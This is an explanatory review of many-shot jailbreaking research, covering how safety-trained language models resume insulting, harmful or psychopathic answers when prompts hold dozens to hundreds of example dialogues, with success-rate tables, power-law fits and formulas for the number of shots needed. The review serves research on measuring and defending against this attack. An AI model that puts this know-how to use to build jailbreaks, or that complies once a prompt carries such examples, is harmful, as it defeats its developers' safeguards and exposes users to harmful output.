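# How suppressed behaviors return in safety-trained language models as in-context examples accumulate

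## What it means for a trained-out behavior to return

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training adjusts its numerical weights to better predict each next token. To write, the model picks a token, appends it, and predicts again from the longer text (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). Nothing in this procedure favors good text over bad. A network that predicts web pages well can continue a recipe or a string of abuse, because the web contains both. Researchers call the network at this stage the base model.

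Predicting a web page is a different aim from helping a user, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which described InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Developers address this difference with post-training, further training that turns the base model into an assistant, or instruct model. Three methods are common.

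In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them. InstructGPT's supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

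*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a training method of the same name that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Given a preferred and a rejected answer, it raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, while a fixed reference model limits how far the weights move. Current training recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and some form of reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data.

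All of these methods make some responses more probable and others less, but none of them targets specific knowledge for deletion. For InstructGPT, the adjustment also took far less computation than the training before it. Türkoğlu reports that the largest models used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total arithmetic) for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for the base model. These figures are from 2022, and the proportions in newer models may differ. The change in behavior also depended on the prompt. In an early test, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than its base model, GPT-3, when the prompt asked for respectful text, but Türkoğlu notes that this advantage disappeared without that request.

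### Learning from the prompt

A prompt can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Through in-context learning, a model adapts to examples it reads just before the question it has to answer. Each example, a question with its answer, is called a shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, compared three conditions: an instruction alone, an instruction with one shot, and an instruction with as many shots as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2%. It remained unclear whether the shots taught GPT-3 unfamiliar tasks or helped it recognize tasks from its training, and the same uncertainty applies to every result on suppressed behaviors.

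The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, limits how many shots a prompt can contain. Windows were often small in mid-2023. The research organization Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 2-70B, released that July, at 4,000 tokens. Windows were hard to lengthen because standard attention, the mechanism by which the network relates tokens to one another, needs computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Developers had to make several kinds of changes at once, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) groups into training data, architecture, and the infrastructure for training and running the models. Epoch AI estimates that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10 to 50, based on data through June 2025. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 2 million tokens in May 2024, and Meta's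 Llama 4 Scout reached 10 million in April 2025.

A model may not make use of all the shots that fit in its context window. Epoch AI also estimated the input length at which each model still scored 80% on two long-context benchmarks. This was about 460 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has the longest window in the table, and about 877,000 for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose window is a tenth as long. Ordinary models struggle to learn standard machine-learning tasks from many examples, and *MachineLearningLM* (2025) addressed this by continuing a model's pretraining on millions of synthetic tasks. The model's accuracy then rose steadily as the prompt went from 8 examples to 1,024. This is a harmless case of the same phenomenon, in which hundreds of shots still have an effect.

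### A model trained never to insult

Suppose a developer post-trains a model never to insult its users. When someone asks how to keep a basil plant alive, it gives polite advice. Now the same person puts a series of written dialogues before the question, and in each one a user asks something harmless and the assistant answers with an insult. The model stays polite after a handful of these dialogues, but with enough of them it may start to insult the user, though nobody has told it to be rude and its weights have not changed. Anil, Durmus and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). On a group of tasks that included insults, five example dialogues had no effect, while 256 consistently elicited the suppressed behavior.

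The example is useful because the questions are innocent and the answers contain nothing dangerous. What changes is only the way the assistant behaves.

A suppressed behavior is one that a model can produce but that its developers have trained it not to produce. Let p(n) be the probability that the model shows the behavior in answer to a new question after n examples of the behavior, or shots, in the prompt. The behavior re-emerges if, with the weights held fixed, p(n) starts near zero at n = 0 and rises to a stated level, such as one half, as n grows. The question must be new because a model that repeats an answer from its own prompt is only copying. The level must be stated because a language model almost never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. A model that insults one user in a hundred after 50 shots has changed, but whether the behavior has returned depends on the level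 chosen. A claim of re-emergence should therefore give both the level and the number of shots.

Three other things can look like re-emergence from outside.

A behavior can return only if the model was capable of it before safety training. If a base model had never encountered insults and in-context examples got the later assistant to produce them, the examples would have taught it something new. Nobody seriously doubts that a base model can produce insults, but there may be real doubt about a specialized technical skill, and testing only the instruct model cannot resolve it. The cleanest solution is to train a model from scratch on known data. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small models on text from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned them on samples from only one. Because they had chosen the original training data,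 they knew that the other four sources were within the models' ability.

A refusal can also disappear because someone changes the weights, for instance by training the model further on rude answers. The changed model can insult a user who sends no examples, and will keep doing so until someone retrains it. Shots leave the weights unchanged, so once they are out of the prompt, p(0) is what it was before and the next user gets a polite answer.

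The remaining look-alike is gradual drift. An assistant's tone might change gradually over a long conversation even though nobody has given it an example of the behavior, in which case something other than shots caused the change. Conversation length can also confound experiments on shots. A prompt with 200 rude dialogues differs from an empty prompt in length as well as content, and models get less accurate as inputs grow, as Epoch AI found on both of its benchmarks. Comparing 200 rude dialogues with 200 polite ones of similar length separates the effect of content from the effect of length. The boundary between drift and shots is imperfect, because once a drifting assistant produces its first insult, that reply stays in the conversation much as a shot would.

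### First sightings

The earliest measurements used very few in-context examples, or shots, because few would fit in the context window. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to respond in ways its developers trained it to avoid. (Anil and colleagues credit Rao and colleagues, also in 2023, with proposing the few-shot version.) Wei and colleagues put between 1 and 20 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before a new request from AdvBench, a collection of about 500. They tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters and the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They scored answers by searching for refusal phrases and using a judging model, with a person deciding where the two disagreed, and averaged the results over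 three repetitions. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests they counted as successful jailbreaks, with a dash for prompts that did not fit in the context window.

| Shots | Vicuna | Llama-2 | QWen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

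In the GPT-4 column, five shots had almost no effect, but at ten shots nearly half the requests succeeded. A tester who stopped at five would have concluded that the examples did nothing. On HarmBench, a second collection of requests, GPT-4's rate went from 11% with no shots to 12% at five and 65% at twenty. The final rate was lower there, but HarmBench is also scored differently, by a judging model alone, so the gap can't be attributed to the requests alone. These models are long out of date and the percentages are no guide to present assistants, but the pattern of little change at few shots followed by a rise has lasted.

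The three open models had windows of 4,096 tokens and could take at most 15 shots, so the shots averaged no more than about 270 tokens each. Claude 2's 100,000-token window, available from July 2023, would hold over 350 shots of that length. We can't tell from this experiment whether Llama-2 would have leveled off at 58% or kept climbing with more shots.

Examples can also reduce harmful behavior. When Wei and colleagues gave Vicuna two examples of refusal before the harmful ones, its rate of harmful responses fell from 87% to 56% with ten harmful examples and from 8% to 1% with one. The rate fell even though the refusals made the prompt longer, so the content of the examples matters and length alone cannot explain the effect.

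Wei and colleagues offered a theory of why so few examples might be enough. They treated the model as a mixture of two sources of text, P = λH + (1 − λ)S, where H produces harmful answers, S produces safe ones, and λ is the share of the harmful source. Safety training makes λ small. Each example of a harmful answer is more probable under H than under S, by a factor whose natural logarithm exceeds some positive number Δ, so each one shifts the balance toward H. Their theorem gives a number of examples k that is sufficient to bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of that of the harmful source alone:

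k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

With illustrative values of Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, 17 harmful examples are enough if λ is one in a million. If training makes λ a million times smaller, or one in a trillion, 31 are enough. That is only 14 more, because the formula depends on the logarithm of λ. For examples of refusal, the corresponding term is ln(1/(1 − λ)), which is almost zero when λ is small, so three examples are enough. Wei and colleagues connect this asymmetry to their finding that one or two refusals already helped.

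The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that each source answers a request the same way whatever dialogues come before it, so that context can change only the balance between the sources. It also depends on λ being greater than zero. Wei and colleagues argue that a value of exactly zero is unrealistic, given the toxic text in training data and the complexity of language. This is reasonable for a model trained on the web, but it is still an assumption, and if λ were zero, the required number of examples would be infinite.

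Arora and colleagues cite the work of Anil and colleagues and Xhonneux and colleagues' *In-Context Learning Can Re-learn Forbidden Tasks* (2024) as evidence that in-context learning can bring back behaviors that fine-tuning had suppressed. The term "re-learn" suggests that fine-tuning erased the behavior, while "re-emerge", which Arora and colleagues also use, suggests that it was there all along. They ask whether post-training changes the model's knowledge of a behavior or only lowers its prior, which is the probability the model gives to the behavior before it has seen any examples.

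Post-training may remove a behavior, or it may only raise the number of shots needed to bring it back. Anil and colleagues found that standard post-training tended to raise that number, but the behavior still returned at some prompt lengths. This fits the idea that the behavior stays in place, though a model that had truly lost it might still pick it up again from enough examples, as it might pick up any new task. With context windows of millions of tokens, the difference matters in practice, because a safeguard that only requires more shots weakens as the room for them grows.

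## How the behavior grows more likely with each added example

How soon a safeguard fails as prompts grow depends on the shape of p(n), the probability of the suppressed behavior after n shots. Learning that shape requires testing the same model at many values of n. Anil and colleagues did this with up to 256 shots in a 2024 study that later work builds on. Most of their runs used Claude 2.0, but one comparison added OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. All five models date from 2023, so the results describe older systems.

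### Three tests and two measures

One test used requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. Anil and colleagues assembled about 2,500 questions in each of four categories that developers' usage policies prohibit: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. They read 200 from each category to check that a direct answer would be harmful. Another test used yes/no questions from a public collection about personality traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, where the suppressed behavior is the answer a person with the trait would give. The insult test, described earlier, used 568 harmless questions written by people.

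To fail the test of prohibited requests, a model must agree to answer and be able to write something harmful. The insult test mostly measures whether the model is willing to insult, and the personality test requires only a one-word answer.

The simpler of the two measures is the success rate, the share of answers that show the behavior. The team used Claude 2.0 itself to classify the answers. They gave it about a dozen hand-labeled examples and had it separate refusals from potentially harmful answers. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test answers. For insults, they asked Claude 2.0 whether an answer contained anything rude.

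The other measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. The researchers choose a question and a harmful answer in advance, put n shots in front of them, and read off the probability that the model gives to that exact answer. The NLL is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over many pairs of questions and answers:

NLL(n) = −average of ln P(answer | n shots, question)

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) means a more probable answer. An answer with a probability of one half has an NLL of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has an NLL of 6.9. The model generates no text in this test, so no responses need to be judged.

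### Success rates for Claude 2.0

The table gives the share of answers to prohibited requests that the classifier counted as harmful.

| Shots | Deception | Illegal or regulated | Discrimination | Violent or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| 8 | 1.17% | 0.00% | 0.78% | 0.39% |
| 16 | 5.86% | 0.39% | 1.95% | 0.00% |
| 32 | 18.36% | 11.72% | 8.20% | 3.91% |
| 64 | 36.72% | 31.25% | 33.20% | 13.67% |
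| 128 | 51.17% | 39.84% | 64.45% | 28.91% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 57.42% | 67.58% | 39.06% |

Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, or about 0.39%, so each entry seems to be based on 256 answers, although the paper reports a sample of 512 questions per category. Up to eight shots, the classifier flagged at most three answers in any category. The drop in the violent or hateful column from one flagged answer at eight shots to none at sixteen is noise.

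After that, the rates in every column rise. Going from 32 to 64 shots raised them by 10 to 25 percentage points. The longest prompts held nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 per shot, and Anil and colleagues saw no plateau. That is debatable for discrimination, because the rate rose only three points between 128 and 205 shots, too little to distinguish a slow increase from a plateau.

Insults came back much sooner than answers to prohibited requests. Claude 2.0's insult rate passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at 256, while its rate on prohibited requests was still about 1% or less at 8 shots. The early rise in insults fits poorly with the paper's statement that five shots had no effect. Either the insult rate climbs very steeply between five and eight shots, or that statement is a loose summary. On the personality questions, all five models gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time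 beyond 128 shots.

The counts don't explain why insults return so early. In the formula from Wei and colleagues, fewer examples are needed if the harmful source has a larger share λ or if each example carries more evidence Δ. Insults may return early because safety training suppressed them less than, say, instructions for a crime, or because an insult in reply to a question about basil is so unlike a polite assistant that each example is stronger evidence.

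### Reading a threshold off the curve

A shot curve plots the probability, or the NLL, against the number of shots. The shot threshold, n*, is the number of shots at which the behavior reaches a stated probability. Interpolating between the rows of rates above, with shots on a logarithmic scale, gives rough values of n* for Claude 2.0.

| Category | n* for 10% | n* for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | about 20 | about 120 |
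| Illegal or regulated | about 30 | about 170 |
| Discrimination | about 35 | about 95 |
| Violent or hateful | about 50 | more than 205 |

One model therefore has a different threshold for each behavior, and the ranking of behaviors by how well training has suppressed them depends on the probability level chosen. Deception is the first to reach 10%, but discrimination, which starts later and climbs more steeply, is the first to reach 50%. Neither level suits every purpose. A developer worried about a single harmful answer among millions of users cares about levels far below 10%, while someone asking what the model usually does cares about 50%.

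Sampling error makes these thresholds uncertain. With 256 answers, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way. If the whole deception curve were up to six points too high or too low, its 50% threshold could be anywhere from about 90 to 140 shots. Such a shift is plausible because Anil and colleagues used the same final questions at every prompt length. This makes the curve smoother because the questions don't vary between rows, but an unusually easy or hard set would shift every row in the same direction.

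The measured success rate also depends on the judge. In a separate run on the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, Anil and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with HarmBench's own labels on 200,000 answers. The two agreed 91% of the time. When they disagreed, HarmBench had labeled the answer harmful 77% of the time and GPT-4 23%, so HarmBench's labels would give a success rate about five points higher on the same answers. After inspecting many of the disputed answers by hand, the team thought GPT-4 was more often right. If a stricter judge lowered every deception rate in the table by five points, the 50% threshold would move from about 120 to about 140 shots, even though the model was the same.

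### Why a success rate of zero can hide a change

Suppose a behavior has a probability of one in a million with no shots and one in ten thousand after four. It has become a hundred times more likely, but a tester who samples 256 answers will almost certainly see none in either case, because the expected number after four shots is only 0.03. The tester would need about 30,000 answers after four shots to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is easy to measure. A table of success rates can therefore contain only zeros while the probability rises quickly, which is why Anil and colleagues used the NLL to look for a mathematical law. They found that it falls as a power law in the number of shots.

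Negative log-likelihood (NLL) also takes little compute to measure. When a model processes a prompt with 100 question-answer pairs, it assigns a probability to every answer given everything before it, so one pass yields an NLL after 0 shots, 1 shot, 2 shots and so on. Measuring a success rate requires generating new answers at each prompt length. However, researchers can measure NLL only if the developer exposes the model's probabilities. Google did not, so Anil and colleagues could not include its models in the comparison.

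The NLL is harder to interpret when answers are long. For prohibited requests, Claude 2.0's NLL was between roughly 400 and 560, so the model gave each particular harmful answer a probability smaller than one in 10¹⁷⁰. Yet it answered harmfully up to 73% of the time, which is possible because any question has vast numbers of harmful answers and the NLL concerns only one of them. On a yes/no question, an NLL of 0.69 means that the model gives the suppressed answer half the time, but the NLL of a long answer can't be converted directly into a rate of harmful answers in this way.

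The NLL of a long answer can also fall because the shots show the model the length, layout and recurring phrases of the answers, which makes another answer in the same style more predictable. Some of the fall may therefore reflect style rather than willingness. One remedy is to check at what NLL the behavior actually appears. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, estimated that on one set of harmful requests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started to give inappropriate answers once the average NLL per token reached about 1.0. Other models or sets of requests would need their own estimates.

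Some evidence suggests that activations inside the network also change gradually. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as each model read the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots. They projected the activations onto two dimensions that mostly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. After one shot, the request lay among the harmful ones. It moved closer to the harmless side with each increase in shots, and lay there after 16. Two dimensions leave out most of what a network represents, and the position of an activation is not a probability. Still, the steady movement is more consistent with the fall in NLL than with a model that is unaffected until it suddenly starts to comply.

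### Narrow and varied examples

In the tests so far, the shots and the final question came from the same category. Anil and colleagues also tested final questions about deception with shots drawn only from discrimination, and the suppressed behavior did not return. When they drew the shots from every category except deception, the success rate was about the same as with deceptive examples.

Examples about discrimination alone were not enough to make the model answer questions about deception, which suggests it learned more than that harmful questions get answers. It also learned more than how to answer the topics shown, since varied examples worked even when none involved deception. The results are consistent with the model inferring what sort of assistant the prompt depicts and how broad a range of harmful questions that assistant is willing to answer.

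A simple calculation shows why variety would matter. Suppose the model assigns probability to two characters, one that answers prohibited questions only about discrimination and one that answers every prohibited question. Suppose also that the narrow character starts out ten times as probable as the broad one. Both are equally likely to produce examples about discrimination, so adding more of these examples leaves the ratio at ten to one. The chance of a harmful answer about deception then cannot exceed 1 in 11, or about 9%. With a starting ratio of a thousand to one, the limit is about 0.1%. A single example on a different prohibited topic rules out the narrow character and removes the limit.

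Anil and colleagues did not test this account, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) has since described in-context learning in similar terms. It treats a model's adoption of a persona, a character whose answers the model reproduces, as a belief with prior odds that the examples update.

A more mundane explanation is that varied examples are more likely to include something that resembles the target question, such as a request about fraud when the target is about deceiving people. A model that mostly imitated the nearest examples would also do well with varied shots and badly with narrow ones. Results on the other categories are consistent with this. When the shots excluded the target's own category, success rates dropped in most categories, though they kept rising with more shots. Deception was less affected than most. On HarmBench,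 shots from the same category as the target question also appeared to raise success rates, mainly when there were few of them. Examples close to the question evidently have more effect, whatever the model infers about the assistant's character.

In Claude 2.0, the narrow prompts failed even though they held as many shots as the varied ones, so length alone could not have brought the behavior back. Later work disputes how general this is. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and concluded that the length of the context mattered more than the content of the shots. They found no consistent advantage for varied topics, and in their main experiments success rates fell over part of the range before rising again. Their prompts also contained an instruction encouraging the behavior, so the two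 studies did not measure the same thing. Their results are a reason to include the equal-length control described earlier when measuring a shot threshold.

### Repeating the measurement

In a partial replication within the original study, a separate part of the team used its own code to test Claude 2.0 on 200 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The success rate at 128 shots was 31%, compared with 2% for the best of the other automated methods that HarmBench's creators had tried on the same model. That 31% is near the bottom of the 29% to 64% range for the four categories in the table above at the same number of shots. The requests and the judge both differed, and either could account for the gap. Behaviors from the categories with the lowest success rates were also the rarest among the shots, and the team warned against treating those low rates as evidence that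 the model was robust.

Anil and colleagues acknowledge two limitations in their conference checklist. Most of the models, data and code are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the main experiments exactly. The results also have no error bars. The researchers argued that, with a fixed computing budget, showing the same trend on several datasets was worth more than a precise result on one. That is a fair defense of the claim that the behavior returns as shots accumulate, since the same pattern appears in every column, but without error bars readers can't tell whether a threshold is 90 or 140 shots.

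The main text reports a 61% success rate on deception at 205 shots without any defense, but the results table reports 72.66%. According to an appendix, the 61% came from questions across all the harm categories. The average across the table's four categories at 205 shots is 59%, which is close to that figure. The main text therefore most likely mislabels the 61% as a result for deception, but no one can check this without the data.

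Ackerman and Panickssery repeated the experiment on an open model, which partly addresses the first limitation because others can download and test it. The replication is not fully independent, because Panickssery also co-wrote the original study. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 test questions from each of three sets of harmful requests and from the original insult data. The table shows the share of the model's answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate. The last column uses as many shots as would reliably fit in their 8,192-token window, up to 48.

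| Test | 0 shots | 4 shots | Most shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5% | 4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1% | 6% | 29% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1% | 3% | 21% |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96% |

As with Claude 2.0, insults returned after far fewer shots than answers to harmful requests, so the difference is not unique to Anthropic's model. The NLL of the suppressed answers also fell as the number of shots grew. GPT-4 Turbo, the second judge, was within three points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every entry in the table. But in a variant of the insult test with a different dialogue format, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 73% of the answers inappropriate, compared with 54% for GPT-4 Turbo on the same answers.

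Ackerman and Panickssery also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A model that would insult a user 30% of the time under random sampling may never do so under greedy decoding, and one that would do so 70% of the time may always do so. A success rate measured this way can therefore jump from low to high, creating an apparent threshold, while the underlying probability changes smoothly.

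Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the measurements to larger models while testing a defense. Without the defense, success rates, measured with Meta's safety classifier LlamaGuard-3, generally rose between 32 and 256 shots. At 256 shots they reached 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaked at 63.5% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 39.5%, but the paper's main table lists both figures as results at 32 shots, while its text puts them at 64 and 256 shots respectively. These two figures are therefore usable as rough levels but not for locating a threshold. The measurements also don't show where the rise began, because they start at 32 shots, by which point the rates for some behaviors have already risen.

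The larger models were clearly more resistant in this test than the small open ones, but their rates were still above zero. A rate of 10% at 256 shots is weak evidence of what would happen at several thousand, which can fit in a million-token window. None of these models was released in 2026.

When Anthropic announced the findings in April 2024, Anil and colleagues reported that they had briefed other developers in advance and put some mitigations in place on Anthropic's own systems. They were still studying how such measures would affect the usefulness of the Claude 3 models. The announcement did not include attack success rates by number of shots for Claude 3, and it is unclear whether any developer has published such rates for a model in current use.

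## The power law: starting level, slope and floor

The power law that Anil and colleagues found for the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a suppressed answer has three adjustable numbers:

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + F

The floor, F, is the value the NLL approaches as the number of shots, n, grows without limit. The starting level, C, is the height of the curve above the floor at one shot, because n^(−α) equals 1 when n is 1. The slope, α, sets how quickly that height shrinks. Each doubling of n multiplies the height by 2^(−α), which is 0.57 for α = 0.8 and 0.87 for α = 0.2. Anil and colleagues describe the starting level as a measure of the zero-shot probability, but this is only approximate because the formula has no finite value at n = 0.

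The two main papers on this subject use K for two different quantities. Anil and colleagues use it for the floor in their power law. Arora and colleagues use it for learning efficiency, which multiplies the number of shots in their own law, and also for the floor when they write out the power law for comparison. Writing F for the floor and κ for learning efficiency avoids the confusion.

When the floor is zero, taking logarithms turns the formula into the equation of a straight line:

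ln NLL = ln C − α ln n

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the line's height at one shot gives C and its steepness gives α. If the floor F is positive, the line flattens as it nears F. Claude 2.0's lines for the four categories of prohibited requests had similar slopes, despite the very different content. On the personality questions, the lines for all five models became straight once the prompts held enough shots.

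### From the curve to a threshold

To find the shot threshold n*, set the NLL equal to a target L and solve for n. Subtracting F, dividing by C and taking the root gives

n* = (C / (L − F))^(1/α)

For a yes/no question with F = 0, C = 5 and α = 0.8, the suppressed answer reaches a probability of one half (an NLL of L = 0.69) after (C/L)^(1/α) ≈ 7.2^1.25, or about 12 shots. Its probability is 0.7% at one shot, 19% at four, 50% at twelve and 80% at fifty, so a smooth power law in the NLL can look like a sudden change in behavior.

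Now suppose a developer doubles C to 10. At one shot the suppressed answer becomes about 150 times less likely, with a probability of 1 in 22,000. The threshold, however, moves only from 12 shots to 28. The same change has a very different effect at other slopes:

| Slope α | n* with C = 5 | n* with C = 10 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 28 | 2.4 times |
| 0.4 | 140 | 800 | 5.7 times |
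| 0.2 | 20,000 | 640,000 | 32 times |

The protection a higher starting level gives therefore depends on the slope. At 340 tokens per shot, the average in the longest prompts of prohibited requests, 28 shots take up less than 10,000 tokens and fit easily in a current context window. Twenty thousand shots take up 6.8 million tokens, which only the longest windows could hold, and 640,000 shots take up more than 200 million.

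Anil and colleagues write that a unit increase in the intercept exponentially increases the number of shots needed. This is right if the intercept means ln C, its height on the logarithmic graph. Adding 1 to ln C multiplies the number of shots needed by e^(1/α), which is 3.5 when α is 0.8 and about 150 when α is 0.2.

A shallow slope also makes the threshold hard to estimate, because a small error in the slope changes the threshold a lot. Ackerman and Panickssery projected the threshold for a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had trained to resist many-shot prompts. Taking an NLL of 1.0 per token as the target, they estimated about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the length of the window they used. Their table gives a slope of 0.011 ± 0.002, apparently per doubling of shots, and a starting level of 0.10 on the logarithmic scale. Those rounded figures imply a threshold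 of about 550 shots at the central slope, and between 200 and 2,200 across the margin.

When the NLL is averaged over many questions, a value of 0.69 means that the average probability of the suppressed answer is at least one half, and it may be well above that. For example, if the model gives the suppressed answer a probability of 99% on half the questions and 25% on the other half, the average NLL is about 0.7 but the average probability is 62%.

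### When no number of shots is enough

Under this formula, a behavior is removed if no number of examples can bring it to the stated probability. This happens when the slope is zero and C + F is above L, because the NLL then stays at C + F however many examples the prompt contains. It also happens when the floor is above L, because L − F is then negative and n* does not exist. Anil and colleagues likewise concluded that an effective remedy should reduce the slope or raise the floor.

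Raising the floor has a much larger effect as it nears the target. In the example with C = 5 and α = 0.8, a floor of 0.4 raises the threshold from 12 shots to 35. A floor of 0.6 raises it to about 150, and a floor of 0.68 to about 2,400. With a floor of 0.69, no number of shots reaches the target.

In practice, it is difficult to show that a floor exists because researchers have to infer it from a limited range of shots. Suppose one model has C = 5, α = 0.2 and F = 0, and another has C = 4.2, α = 0.288 and F = 0.8. Both curves start at 5, reach 1.65 at 256 shots, and differ by at most 0.2 in between. Yet the first model gives the suppressed answer half the time at 20,000 shots, while the second never reaches that rate. With noisy measurements up to 256 shots, researchers could not confidently tell whether training had removed the behavior or only delayed its return for a long time.

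A floor above 0.69 is evidence of removal only when the answer is a single choice such as yes or no. Suppose a model always insults the user but chooses evenly among a million insults. The floor for each insult would be an NLL of 13.8, even though the behavior had returned completely.

### The same law on ordinary tasks

The power law also holds on tasks unrelated to safety. Anil and colleagues tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six public question sets and found that the NLL of the correct answers followed power laws in the number of shots. The sets were TriviaQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), LogiQA (logical reasoning), and CommonsenseQA and CREAK (both on everyday knowledge).

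They took this as some evidence that suppressed behaviors return through ordinary in-context learning. If a model picks up the pattern of an insulting assistant in the same way as the pattern of a trivia quiz, we don't need a special weakness in its safety training to explain the insults. It would also be hard to stop the model from learning to insult without damaging its ability to learn tasks like the quiz.

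The similar curves are suggestive but not strong evidence that models learn from harmful examples and from ordinary ones through the same mechanism. Power laws fit many kinds of data, and two processes can produce curves of the same shape for different reasons. One result also points the other way. Ackerman and Panickssery trained a small model to resist harmful examples, and it did just as well as the original on a task it could learn only from examples, labeling each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. The two kinds of learning may share a mechanism, but in that model the training weakened one and left the other largely intact.

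A closer harmless comparison is a task whose examples contradict something the model already prefers. In a flipped-label task, the examples might label cheerful sentences "negative" and gloomy ones "positive", and the model has to follow these labels despite the words' ordinary meanings. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, reported that large numbers of examples can override such biases from pretraining. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* used their version of the task, with sentences from financial news and three swapped labels, to check that its account of in-context learning applied to more than personas.

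Earlier results were mixed on whether in-context examples can override what a model learned in pretraining. According to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), large models could follow flipped labels after 16 examples per class, an ability that appeared only as models grew. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested models with 40 to 70 billion parameters and found that accuracy on flipped labels rose well above chance but leveled off below accuracy on the normal labels. It concluded that some preferences from pretraining have an effect that examples cannot overcome. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that models relying on examples alone still performed very poorly when "yes" and "no" were swapped.

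A permanent preference would appear in the power law as a positive floor. The 2023 experiments stopped at the models' maximum input size, and over a short range a shallow slope looks much like a floor. Agarwal and colleagues' finding makes the shallow slope more plausible for some tasks but does not rule out a floor for others.

### A toy model with a slope of one

Anil and colleagues also tried to explain why the NLL follows a power law, using a simplified version of a transformer, the type of network behind these models. A transformer moves information between tokens through attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average of vectors (lists of numbers) stored at earlier tokens.

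In the toy model, the early layers gather the information in each shot onto that shot's last token. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the vectors that one particular head would read from those tokens. In a middle layer, this head gives every shot equal weight, so its output is the plain average:

h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The later layers combine h with the final question x to produce an answer. The shots affect the answer only through h, so the probability of the suppressed behavior is some function f(x + h).

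The shots are a random sample, so their vectors scatter around a mean v. The average h scatters around the same mean, but its variance is only 1/n of the variance of a single shot. To see what this does to the probability, expand f around x + v. The first-order effect of the scatter cancels out on average, because deviations in opposite directions offset each other. The second-order effect depends on the squared deviations, which never cancel, and their average size is proportional to 1/n. This gives

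average of f(x + h) ≈ f(x + v) + A/n

where A depends on how sharply f curves and how much the shots vary. The distance from the limit therefore falls as n^(−1), which is a slope of 1. (The published derivation omits a factor of one half from the second-order term, but this changes only A.)

For example, suppose h is a single number, f is 1 − h², and the shots have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.2. The average probability is then 0.75 − 0.2/n, which is 55% at one shot, 65% at two and 70% at four, so the gap to 75% halves each time the number of shots doubles. Near a limit above zero, a small change in probability produces a proportional change in the NLL, so the NLL also has a slope of 1, and its floor is −ln f(x + v).

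The derivation shows that the probability approaches a limit, but not that it does so from below. The direction depends on the sign of A, which the model does not determine. If f were h² instead of 1 − h², the average would be 0.25 + 0.2/n, and additional shots would make the behavior less likely.

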